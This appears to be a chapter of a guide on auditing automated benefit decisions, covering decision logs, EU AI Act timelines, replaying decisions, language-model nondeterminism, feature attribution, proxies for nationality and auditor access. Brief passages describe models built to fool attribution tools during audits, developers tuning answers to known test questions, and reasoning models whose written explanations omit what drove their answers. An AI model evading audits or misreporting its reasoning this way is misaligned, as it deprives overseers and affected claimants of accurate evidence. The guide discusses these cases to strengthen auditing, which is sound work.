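A reviewer reading this log would conclude that the agent drafted a notice, looked up one more document and sent the notice. She wouldn't know that a check had refused the first version, so she couldn't decide R3. If the log had omitted two of the five document lookups instead, the action coverage rate would still have been 80%, but she could have decided R3. These percentages share a weakness with the agency's accuracy figure, because they count every omission equally. They help compare logging systems, but a reviewer still has to check whether the log contains the fields for each rule. Nian and colleagues offer no evidence on how high the percentages should be.

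Measuring coverage also requires knowing how many events should have occurred. The example assumes that someone knows the agent took ten steps, but an auditor with only the log would see eight. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, suggests dividing the number of expected events found in the record by the number that should have occurred, with the second number taken from a source other than the log. At the agency, the bank's list shows 2,000 stopped payments, so there should be 2,000 approvals. If the log contains 1,940, coverage is 97%. If the agency took the expected number from its log instead, it would calculate coverage as 100%. Even a correct figure of 100% would not account for events that nobody thought to expect.

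Agents also choose between ways of doing a task, and an ordinary log shows only the one they took. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes a "decision artifact" that also records the options considered, the policy versions in force and the reasons for rejecting each alternative. In Chernov's test, an auditor could answer all six questions from this record but only two from a log that showed whether the software had allowed or denied each request. Chernov devised both the questions and the format, so the result mostly confirms that the format contains what its designer wanted. The record could still help a reviewer of R4 find out why the agent recommended a hold instead of asking for a newer payslip, if it could have asked for one.

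### The legal minimum

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by Annex I, which concerns products under existing EU safety laws. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, so an EU agency like the invented one would probably have to comply from the earlier date.

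According to the information site *Digital Omnibus on AI*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I. Many older guides therefore give different dates. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that lawmakers chose fixed delays instead of an earlier plan to tie the dates to the Commission's assessment of readiness.

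The EU AI Act requires logging of events relevant to spotting risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation in use. These purposes don't include checking each decision against the user's own policy, so a log could probably satisfy Article 12 and still lack the payslip date that R1 needs.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act covers *providers*, broadly the organisations that develop a system and put it on the market. As worded before the July amendment, it requires them to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 covers *deployers*, the organisations that use the system. A developer's guide, *EU AI Act Article 12 delay* (2026), gives the same six-month minimum for them. Osborne Clarke's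 *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's exact current wording, with the additions and deletions marked.

The Act doesn't set a technical format for logs. Two standards projects address logging: ISO/IEC 24970, an international project on logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, a European draft that also covers transparency and human oversight. A developer's post, *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026), reported that no ISO standard for this purpose was final in May 2026. The July amendment replaced the start date given in the post's title. Organisations should check the current status of either standard before relying on it.

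The Australian government's technical standard for its agencies' use of AI requires them, under *Statement 4*, to provide "end-to-end auditability". This may include logging the system version and who changed the system, under what authority and why. Agencies may switch the capture of inputs and outputs on or off, but an agency that switched it off would have difficulty meeting R2.

### How much to keep, and for how long

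Detailed records need not add much computing time. Nian and colleagues report that a tool some of them helped develop added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each action while it checked the action against policy and wrote a signed record, compared with the 1 to 30 seconds they say a language model usually takes to respond. The measurement excludes long-term storage and staff time, which probably cost more than the added computing. If a caseworker needs five minutes to write up each of the 2,000 holds, the work takes the agency about 167 hours a quarter.

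The agency doesn't need full decision records for the 38,000 paid claims. Brandes would limit these records to matters that were genuinely unsettled, and most paid claims were not. R1 and R2 still apply to paid claims, so the agency needs a short automatic record of the document dates, model version, inputs and outcome, but nobody has to write an explanation.

Staff may also respond to record-keeping by making the records look better instead of improving the decisions. Brandes cites Chappidi and colleagues' survey of 100 practitioners. Most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation viewed the change positively, but some described colleagues who adjusted or falsified entries. In one account, people changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

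Personal data is the harder problem. Nian and colleagues list possible remedies, including redaction, restricted access and selective recording, but don't show which of them preserve enough evidence for an audit. The right remedy probably varies by field. A full copy of the caseworker's screen holds far more about claimant 20417 than R2 requires, since a list of the displayed fields would show whether the caseworker could see a nationality field. The copy of the payslip is harder to give up, because without it nobody could tell whether the scanner misread the date. R2 also requires the agency to keep some personal data, because nobody can compare hold rates by nationality if the agency has deleted everyone's nationality. The agency would have to keep that field where neither the model nor the caseworkers can see it.

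A six-month minimum may be too short for the claimant. If she has a year to appeal against the hold of 21 January, and the agency deletes its logs after six months, an appeal in September would come after the evidence was gone. The agency would do better to keep records until the last date on which someone can challenge the decision, and to suspend deletion while a case is open. It can delete the most intrusive items earlier if no rule or use depends on them. When it deletes a record on schedule, a one-line entry with the date and the retention rule would let a later reviewer see that the record was deleted rather than lost.

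## Reconstructing what the system knew when it decided

Claim 15502 reached the benefits agency on 8 January 2026. The agency was still using version 2.2 of its model, which scored claims from 0 to 100 and flagged any claim scoring 70 or more for a hold. The claim scored 72, and the agency stopped the payment on 9 January. In March the claimant objected, and a reviewer ran the claim through version 2.2 again. This time it scored 64, so the agency should apparently have paid.

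The model hasn't changed, but the reviewer took the inputs from the agency's live database, which includes a correction the claimant's employer made to her income record on 16 January. To repeat the decision of 9 January, the reviewer needs its *input context*, which is everything available to the system when it decided, including documents, instructions and default values.

### From document to model input

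The model never received the income record itself. Software turned it into a *feature*, one of the input variables that the model uses.

| Step | Income | Time in current job |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Employer's return to the tax office: £1,500 a month | Claim form: start date left blank |
| Extracted value | 1,500 | None |
| Derived feature | Gap between the return and the £1,200 the claimant declared: 300 / 1,200 = 25% | Months in job: impossible to calculate |
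| Default | Not needed | 0 months |
| Model input | 25 | 0 |

The model adds 0.4 points for each percentage point of gap, so the 25% gap added 10 points to the 62 from the other inputs, for a total of 72. But the employer's figure of £1,500 wrongly included £240 of travel expenses. With the corrected figure of £1,260, the gap is £60 / £1,200, or 5%, which adds 2 points, for a total of 64.

A mistake can happen at any step, so the reviewer needs the value at each one. If the agency kept only the model input of 25, she could repeat the score but couldn't tell whether a scanner had misread the income. If it kept only the source document, she would also need the formula in use that day. A later formula that divided the gap by the larger income would give 20% from the same two figures.

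If default values aren't marked, a reviewer may not be able to tell them from the claimant's answers. A stored 0 could mean that the claimant started her job this month or that she skipped the question. Cobbe and colleagues list the handling of missing values among the human choices that can change a model's output. The agency should mark each default and keep the version of the table it came from.

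*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes a similar problem with outputs. In its tests of AI agents on financial tasks, the software looked for a decision in each model's answer. If it found none, it entered the last option on the list, which for suspicious transactions was "investigate". The logs didn't mark these entries, so nobody can now separate the models' decisions from the software's default entries.

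### Values as they stood at the time

The hold on claim 15502 may have been reasonable even though the income figure was wrong, because R4 depends on what the agency knew on 9 January. A replay with the corrected figure shows whether the agency should pay the claimant now, which is a separate question.

Overwritten data can also hide a violation. Suppose the agency held a claim that had scored 64, and a later update to the claimant's records raised the score to 72. A replay on current data would make the hold look correct.

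The simplest protection is to copy the values at every step into the decision record when the model runs. The agency could instead use a database that never overwrites anything and stores, with each value, the period it describes and the day the agency received it. The £1,260 figure arrived on 16 January, so a search for what the agency knew on 9 January would return £1,500.

A saved copy of the model's input is better evidence of what the model received than a search of the database, which shows only what it should have received. An agency that has both can compare them. A mismatch would mean that something went wrong between the database and the model.

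### What to keep for a language model

Suppose the agency also uses a language model to read each flagged claimant's file and write a summary for the caseworker. The input is now mostly text, and the record needs more items:

- the full instructions, including any that a supplier added
- the passages that a search retrieved, such as paragraphs of the policy manual, in the wording of that day
- the results of every tool the model called, such as a database lookup
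- anything the software cut because the input was too long
- the exact model version
- the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a recording system that identifies each request to a model by its system message (the standing instructions), user messages, model identifier, tool definitions and required output format. A reviewer also needs the sampling settings, which the paper's list doesn't include.

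The main sampling setting is *temperature*. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next *token* (a word or part of a word), and at higher values it picks other tokens more often. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) warns that default temperatures differ between providers and may change over time, so a reviewer can't tell from a blank entry which value applied.

A log entry can also be filled in but wrong. Khatchadourian's logs recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the requests didn't include that setting, so the models ran at the provider's default. He recommends recording both the setting the developer asked for and the one the software sent. Some reasoning models don't accept a temperature of zero, according to *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language skills.

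The record should also separate facts from the model's interpretation of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats a tool's response as an observation and the model's account of what it means as an interpretation. Suppose a register lookup returns "no match" and the model writes "the employer does not exist". If the log stores both as "messages", a reviewer could easily mistake the model's conclusion for something the register reported.

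### What the caseworker saw

The claimant had explained the £240 in a letter enclosed with her claim form. The letter was on page 14 of her file, but the software sent only the first 12 pages to the language model.

| Item | In the agency's files on 9 January | Reached a model | On the caseworker's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income return | £1,500 | 25% gap | "Undeclared income" |
| Letter about the £240 | Yes | No | No |
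| Job start date | Blank | 0 months | "New in job" |
| Nationality | Yes | No | Yes |

A reviewer who reads the whole file might blame the language model for ignoring the letter, but the model never received it. The caseworker didn't overlook it either, unless she was supposed to open the full file. The agency is still responsible for the hold, because it had the letter and didn't take it into account.

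The record of the screen also shows that the caseworker could see the claimant's nationality, which neither model received, and "New in job", which nobody had established.

The trade publication TechTarget raises the same concern about hiring software, where a manager may see only a summary of an interview. It recommends recording what evidence was available, what the software did with it, and what the human reviewer saw, accepted or changed.

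### Replaying a decision

A *replay* runs the stored inputs through the stored version of the system to see whether the same decision results.

1. Choose the decision and define a match. For claim 15502, this could mean the same score or only a score on the same side of 70.
2. Load the stored inputs and the stored versions of the model, formulas, defaults and threshold. Disconnect the live databases.
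3. Block outside effects, so that the replay can't stop a payment or send a notice. If an agent calls tools, supply their stored results.
4. Run the system and compare each value with the record, from the extracted income to the decision.
5. Save the replay as a new record linked to the original, and state what it held fixed.

Step 3 is hard for agents because an agent may make a call on replay that it didn't make originally. The stored answers won't include a response to that call, so Khatchadourian advises setting a rule for such calls beforehand.

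*NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that records agents' runs and offers four kinds of replay. The "exact" kind needs the same model weights (the numbers a model learned in training), software, data and environment. According to *NovaFabric*, if a replay can't run as requested, a refusal is more useful than a weaker version run without notice. A reviewer would be worse off believing she had tested version 2.2 when the software had substituted 2.3 than having no result.

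The system in *The Log is the Agent* instead reuses the model's recorded answers from the log and never calls the model again, so the replay gives the same result every time. The replay can show whether the rest of the software handled those answers as recorded, but not whether the model would give them again.

If claim 15502 scores 72 again, the stored inputs and model version are enough to explain the score. The match doesn't show whether the £1,500 was right or whether the hold followed the policy. Matching only the "held" result is weaker evidence, since any score from 70 to 100 would produce that result.

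If the replay produces a different decision, the reviewer should look for the earliest step at which the replay and the record differ. In her March replay, the first difference was the extracted income, 1,260 instead of 1,500. If all the inputs match and the score still differs, she may have the wrong version of the system, someone may have altered the record, or the system may not always give the same answer for the same inputs.

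A replay may be impossible because the inputs or the model are gone, or because the decision rested on a caseworker's judgment. The record should then state this, as Brandes requires, so that nobody mistakes a person's judgment for a computation. A failed replay isn't a violation, and the reviewer can still check R1 and R3 from dates and times.

### When identical inputs give different outputs

A simple scoring model normally gives the same score for the same inputs, so one replay is enough, but a language model may give different results for the same inputs even at a temperature of zero.

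Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports a test in which the open model Qwen3-235B was sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

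This happens because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. A claimant's summary could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server.

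The researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the method into SGLang, a program for running language models. An agency that runs its own model can probably accept the slower speed for decisions about people's money, but an agency that rents a model depends on its provider to offer the method.

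Different wording doesn't necessarily mean a different decision, since both birthplaces are correct. Khatchadourian measured decisions, on two sets of up to 50 invented cases. On the data-repair cases, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case all three runs ended in "quarantine", but only one called the tool that refers the case to a human. Under a rule like R3, that difference could matter more than the decision.

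These Claude runs used the provider's default temperature, so ordinary random sampling may explain much of the variation. But when GPT-OSS 20B ran locally at temperature zero with a fixed *seed* (the starting number for random choices), it also changed its decision on 7 of 50 compliance cases over eight runs each, while Qwen 2.5 7B changed none. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed seed replayed exactly. Reviewers should therefore measure the repeatability of each system they review.

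Three repeats are too few to reliably show whether a system's decision varies. Khatchadourian calculates that if a system gives one decision 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all give the same decision with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. Eight runs will all give the same decision 43% of the time. If the less common decision has probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent repeats is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives the number of repeats needed for a 95% chance of seeing that decision.

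| How often the system gives the other decision | Repeats for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

About 30 repeats seems a sensible minimum for one disputed decision, though 30 identical results would still be compatible with a different result nearly 10% of the time. The reviewer should spread the repeats over different times of day, since server load affects the output, and report the count, such as "27 of 30 replays led to a hold", instead of just "reproduced". If the other three led to payment, the record may be accurate, but the claimant's payment was held partly by chance. A policy should specify how much chance variation it allows.

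### Models that change or disappear

A provider that hosts a model can change it without telling customers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for a single token, along with the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. Those probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts.

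They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had 2.2 per year, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none. Nobody confirmed the changes. Two providers said they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, though any of these could change the output of a replay.

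An agency could run this test on its own supplier for about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The test works only if the provider returns probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter did. If the test shows a shift between January and March, a different result in March is weak evidence against the January record. If the model's weights are public, the agency can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy.

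Once a provider withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can replay its decisions, but the stored output is still useful. If the record is genuine, it proves what the system wrote and, with a record of the screen, what the caseworker saw. The reviewer can also check the output against the evidence from the same day. If the system wrote in its summary that the claimant "offered no explanation" but her letter contains one, the reviewer can find the error without a replay.

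A stored output can't show how often the model would have written the same thing. The reviewer can't make up for this by asking a newer model why the old one reached its conclusion. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes a rationale that a model invents afterwards from a record of the choice.

### Tracing data across organisations

The mistake in claim 15502 began outside the agency. The employer's payroll firm had coded travel expenses as pay, the tax office passed the figure on, and the agency's software compared it with the claim. The agency's records show only that it received a figure of £1,500.

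Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, propose recording the whole chain of data that leads to a decision and the effects that follow from it. They observe that people usually lose sight of data once it crosses a boundary between software components or organisations. When organisations share personal data, each should record when it did so, who sent and received the data, on what basis, and under what conditions. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (2021) adds that the records should show how each party processed the data and configured its systems. With such records, the reviewer could trace the £1,500 back to the payroll firm, and the agency could look for other claimants with the same employer.

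Suppliers of language models are harder to trace. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add instructions to a model but can see only its own. The agency might accurately record its own instructions and never learn that a supplier had told the model to "flag any inconsistency". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that suppliers keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. It adds that some risks arise only when several suppliers' products interact, so no single supplier may know of them.

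The agency has the most leverage before it signs the contract. Cobbe and colleagues recommend a right to audit, and the contract could also require the supplier to keep the instructions, model version and settings for each request for as long as claimants can appeal. If the supplier considers its instructions a trade secret, it could show them to the auditor in confidence.

Whatever the contract terms, the agency can store exactly what it sent and what came back. The reviewer can then at least tell whether the £1,500 was already wrong when the agency sent it. If the supplier refuses to release the rest, she should report any rule that depends on a missing record as undecidable, and name the record and the company that holds it.

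The agency should answer for that gap as it would for one in its own records. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, a 2019 consultation draft by the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, gives the organisation that uses a bought-in system primary responsibility for ensuring that the system can produce explanations of its decisions.

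## Finding out which features drove a decision

The reviewer can use the stored inputs of 9 January to repeat the score of 72 for claim 15502. Under R2, nationality must not affect the decision, so she also needs to know which inputs did. She needs separate evidence for whether a feature was available, whether the model used it, and whether it changed this outcome.

The claimant's nationality was in the agency's files and on the caseworker's screen, but neither model received it. The scoring model added one point because she filed on paper, but without that point the claim would have scored 71 and the agency would still have held it. The 25% income gap added 10 points and changed the outcome, because without them the claim would have scored 62, below the threshold of 70.

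### Dividing up a score

*Feature attribution* gives each feature a share of the difference between one person's score and a reference score. The best-known methods use the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose the reference is a claimant who has been in her job for five years and has never changed address, but otherwise matches claimant 15502. She scores 40. Claimant 15502 has 0 months in her job (the default for a blank answer) and three address changes. Entering only the 0 months raises the reference score to 48, entering only the address changes raises it to 54, and entering both raises it to 72. Together the two features add 32 points, but their separate effects sum to only 22, so the points each one adds depend on which the reviewer enters first.

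| Order of entry | Points from time in job | Points from address changes |
|---|---|---|
| Time in job first | 48 − 40 = 8 | 72 − 48 = 24 |
| Address changes first | 72 − 54 = 18 | 54 − 40 = 14 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 13 | 19 |

The two averages add up to 32, the whole difference between 40 and 72. For a model with *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

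where *S* runs over every set of features that excludes *i*, |S| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(S) is the score with the claimant's own values for the features in *S* and the reference values for the rest. Twenty features give about a million combinations, so software usually works from a sample of them.

The shares depend on the reference. If the agency compared claimant 15502 with someone who had also moved three times, address changes would get a share of zero and time in job would get 18 points. Some versions of the method fill in the other values from similar claimants instead of a fixed reference. These versions can give a share to a feature that is not an input to the model, because that feature is correlated with one that is. With a fixed reference and an exact calculation, a nonzero share for nationality would prove that the model used it, but a share of zero would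 not prove that the model did not use it, since a feature can raise the score in one combination and lower it in another, and these effects can cancel out.

Explanations of which features drove a decision can conflict and mislead. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) found that different methods often ranked features differently for the same prediction, and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) tested two popular attribution tools, which generate artificial inputs to probe a model. The paper describes models built to discriminate against real people but apply a harmless rule to those artificial inputs, so the tools attributed the models' decisions to harmless features.

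*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) shows that ordinary data preparation, such as sorting ages into bands, can change the apparent importance of age and race without any tampering with the model. If the benefits agency replaced its count of address changes with three yes/no features, one for each year, the influence of address changes might be split into three small entries, and time in job could move to the top of the list. A reviewer should therefore ask for the reference, the method and the feature definitions along with any attribution, and check whether the ranking stays the same after a reasonable change to each.

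### Changing one input and running the model again

A *counterfactual test* changes only one input and reruns the model. For claim 15502, the score is 62 with a gap of zero, 54 with five years in the job and 48 with no address changes. Any one of these changes would have led to payment, so all three features were decisive, although the Shapley method gives them different shares. The agency could truthfully give the claimant any of the three as its reason. It might prefer to cite frequent changes of address rather than say that it counted a blank answer as zero.

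The scoring model doesn't receive nationality, so a reviewer can't test it by changing only a person's nationality. If it did receive nationality, a single case where that change turned a payment into a hold would prove that the model broke R2. A vendor that advertises a clean result from such a test on this model has shown only that nationality isn't an input.

The test is more useful for the language model, whose input is text containing names, birthplaces and schools. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested several leading models on job applications that differed in signs of the applicant's race or gender. Instructions to avoid bias had seemed to work in simpler tests, but with realistic details such as a company description and a limit on interviews, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of black and female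 candidates. The agency should therefore test with complete case files and its real instructions.

Changing one input can also produce an impossible person, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The model probably had no similar cases to learn from, so its output for her may reveal little about how it treats real people.

### Models that people can read

*Inherently interpretable* models, such as points-based scorecards and short decision trees, need no separate explanation because a person can follow them from the inputs to the result. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argued that organisations should use such models for serious decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards, since an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be the same as the model.

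A reviewer can read an interpretable model to determine whether the software used nationality as an input. The answer holds for every possible claimant, not just those the reviewer tested. But the reviewer can't learn from the model whether or how the caseworker used the nationality on her screen, or which permitted features carry information about nationality, since the latter depends on the population of claimants.

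### When address history stands in for nationality

A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about another one. Suppose 4,000 of the agency's 40,000 claims came from foreign nationals, who had moved more often than citizens.

| Group | Claims | Held | Share held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign nationals, three or more address changes | 2,000 | 450 | 22.5% |
| Foreign nationals, fewer | 2,000 | 50 | 2.5% |
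| Citizens, three or more address changes | 3,000 | 675 | 22.5% |
| Citizens, fewer | 33,000 | 825 | 2.5% |

The agency held 12.5% of foreign nationals' claims and 4.2% of citizens' claims overall, but when claims were grouped by number of address changes, it held both at the same rate within each group. Foreign nationals filed 10% of all claims but 40% of those with three or more address changes, so a rule based on address changes affects them disproportionately.

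Whether this breaks R2 depends on what "affect" means. If R2 forbids only the use of nationality as an input, the model complies. If it also forbids features that disadvantage foreign nationals without good reason, the reviewer must check whether frequent moves are good evidence of fraud. UK equality law, which treats nationality as part of race, takes the second approach. Such a practice is indirect discrimination unless the organisation can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

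The results of the investigations help show whether a feature is equally strong evidence of fraud for different groups. Suppose staff found fraud in 270 of the 675 held claims from citizens who had moved often (40%), but in only 90 of the 450 held claims from foreign nationals who had moved often (20%). Frequent moves would then be much weaker evidence of fraud for foreign nationals, perhaps because new arrivals tend to move between temporary lodgings. This comparison assumes that staff investigated both groups equally thoroughly.

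The auditor needs every claimant's nationality to calculate these figures, so the agency has to keep that field even though the model must never receive it.

Dropping the address feature may not solve the problem, since a retrained model could rely more on the language of the application form. The reviewer can look for such substitutes by training a second model to predict nationality from the scoring model's inputs. If it predicts well, the inputs contain information about nationality, but she would still have to check whether the scoring model uses it.

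### A language model's own account of its reasons

A reviewer can ask a language model why it recommended a hold, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Both explanations are themselves model outputs and may leave out what determined the answer, so they may not give the grounds that R4 requires.

A model's explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by arranging example questions so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often and gave other reasons for it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint at the answer and kept the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek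 R1 in 39%. These rates may differ for newer models.

Tests that use planted hints may exaggerate how often a model's written reasoning leaves out what influenced its answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that when a hint was too complicated to use without working through it in writing, the models nearly always showed the work. Written reasoning may therefore be good evidence about a difficult calculation. It is poor evidence about nationality bias, because a model can treat a foreign name as suspicious without writing any steps. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, changing the applications revealed bias that the written reasoning gave no sign of.

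A stated reason can still be evidence against the agency. If the model writes "the claimant is a foreign national, so the risk is higher", the reviewer has strong grounds to look for a breach of R2. If it mentions only payslips, she has learned little about whether nationality affected the recommendation. She can test the payslip reason by removing the discrepancy from the file and running the model several more times. If it keeps recommending a hold, the discrepancy probably wasn't needed for the recommendation.

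### How much access an auditor needs

The tests so far work only if the agency lets the reviewer run its models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the levels of access in the table below. The last column shows how they apply to R2.

| Access | What the auditor can do | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Choose inputs and read the outputs | Does the recommendation change when only the stated nationality does? |
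| Some internal values ("grey-box") | Also read, for example, the probabilities behind an output | Does nationality make "hold" more likely even when the recommendation stays the same? |
| Full internal access ("white-box") | Examine the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain it | Does the model infer nationality from other details and use it? |
| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Read the code, training data and internal test results; get help from the developers | Why did the developers include address changes, and did they check for proxies? |

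Full internal access doesn't include the documents. An auditor with every weight in the model may have no idea why someone chose its inputs.

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are too weak for a rigorous audit. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. She also can't separate the model from filters placed around it, and a developer who knows the test questions can adjust the answers to them without correcting the fault. With internal access, she can search for failures more efficiently and study the mechanism behind them. In a later example that required such access, Karvonen and Marks found and neutralised the patterns of internal activity associated with race and gender, which cut the difference in interview rates to below 2.5% in every setting.

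Cen and Alur call query access the necessary minimum and stress its advantages. The company does not have to open its model or data. The same test works on different systems and remains usable after a developer changes the training method. Querying costs less, so auditors can repeat it often, and they can use it for prospective audits. The company would also find it hard to disown the evidence, because the output came from the system itself, whereas a design document shows only what someone intended. Cen and Alur concede that queries reveal nothing about developers' intentions or whether they followed good practice, and may not give an injured person the evidence needed for a legal claim.

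They propose treating the audit as a *hypothesis test* when choosing any further access. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as "nationality makes no difference", and sets in advance how unlikely the results must be under that presumption before she rejects it. Suppose the agency's language model also recommends "hold" or "pay". She takes 400 real files, makes a copy of each with only the nationality changed, and finds that the recommendation differs in 20 pairs. The foreign version got the hold in 16 of them, and the citizen version in 4. If nationality made no difference, either version would be equally likely to get the hold in each of the 20 pairs, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.2% of the time. This is below her threshold of 5%, so she rejects the presumption.

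She found this out using only queries, in 800 runs. A split of 11 to 9 would not have shown that nationality makes no difference, since the test might have been too small to detect a modest effect or might have changed the wrong details. If the law instead required the agency to prove that nationality makes no difference, she would need much more evidence.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since a necessary minimum can also be insufficient. They differ over what more an auditor should normally get. Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary, because auditors can't design a new procedure for every system. For R2, queries are enough to expose many breaches with little effort, but a finding of compliance should also rest on the documents and the claimants' nationalities, and on internal access if the system is a language model.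 Casper and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose their access and methods, so that readers can tell whether a model passed a thorough search or only answered a few dozen questions well.

### Rights to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien and Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but a counterfactual explanation of how far different personal data would have changed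 the result might be.

The benefits agency might argue that Article 15(1)(h) doesn't apply because a caseworker approves each hold. This is weak if she approves 300 at once, or if she draws strongly on the score, as in the SCHUFA case. Article 86 of the EU AI Act avoids the dispute because it covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of" the output of most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. It gives people who are seriously affected a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide that right. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, claimants probably can't rely on it until the rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027.

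US rules are older and more specific, but cover only credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a rejected applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. Failing to reach the qualifying score is not a sufficient reason. Under the official commentary, a lender may, for example, pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or for all applicants. These two attribution methods compare the applicant with different groups, so they can produce different reasons for the same refusal. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

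Companies often object that explanations would disclose trade secrets. The Austrian court also asked the EU court about this. The EU court held that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides case by case how much the person may see. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. US lenders give reasons without publishing their scoring formulas.

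The objection is stronger when an auditor wants access to the whole model, because a leaked copy could be very valuable. Casper and colleagues suggest letting her run any analysis on the company's computers without being able to copy the model, having her work in a secure room, and binding her by contract. Some cryptographic proofs can also establish facts about a model without revealing it.

Even a perfect explanation of an individual decision would not settle R2. If the agency tells a foreign claimant that her three address changes led to the hold, the reason is true and she may be able to dispute the count, but she can't tell from it that the same feature mainly affects foreign nationals.

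### Australia's aged-care algorithm

In Australia, a government assessor interviews an older person who wants help at home and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. Separate algorithms then set the person's funding level and priority in the queue. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, so it could in principle be as readable as a list of points. But on 26 October 2026, a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, called the tool a "technological black box".

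According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman's report found that public information did not adequately explain how answers became results in aged-care decisions. The health department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that miscalculated welfare debts. One recommendation called for plain-language explanations, a route to review, and publication of the rules and algorithms. The other called for a body to audit automated decisions. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, welcomed this but said it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

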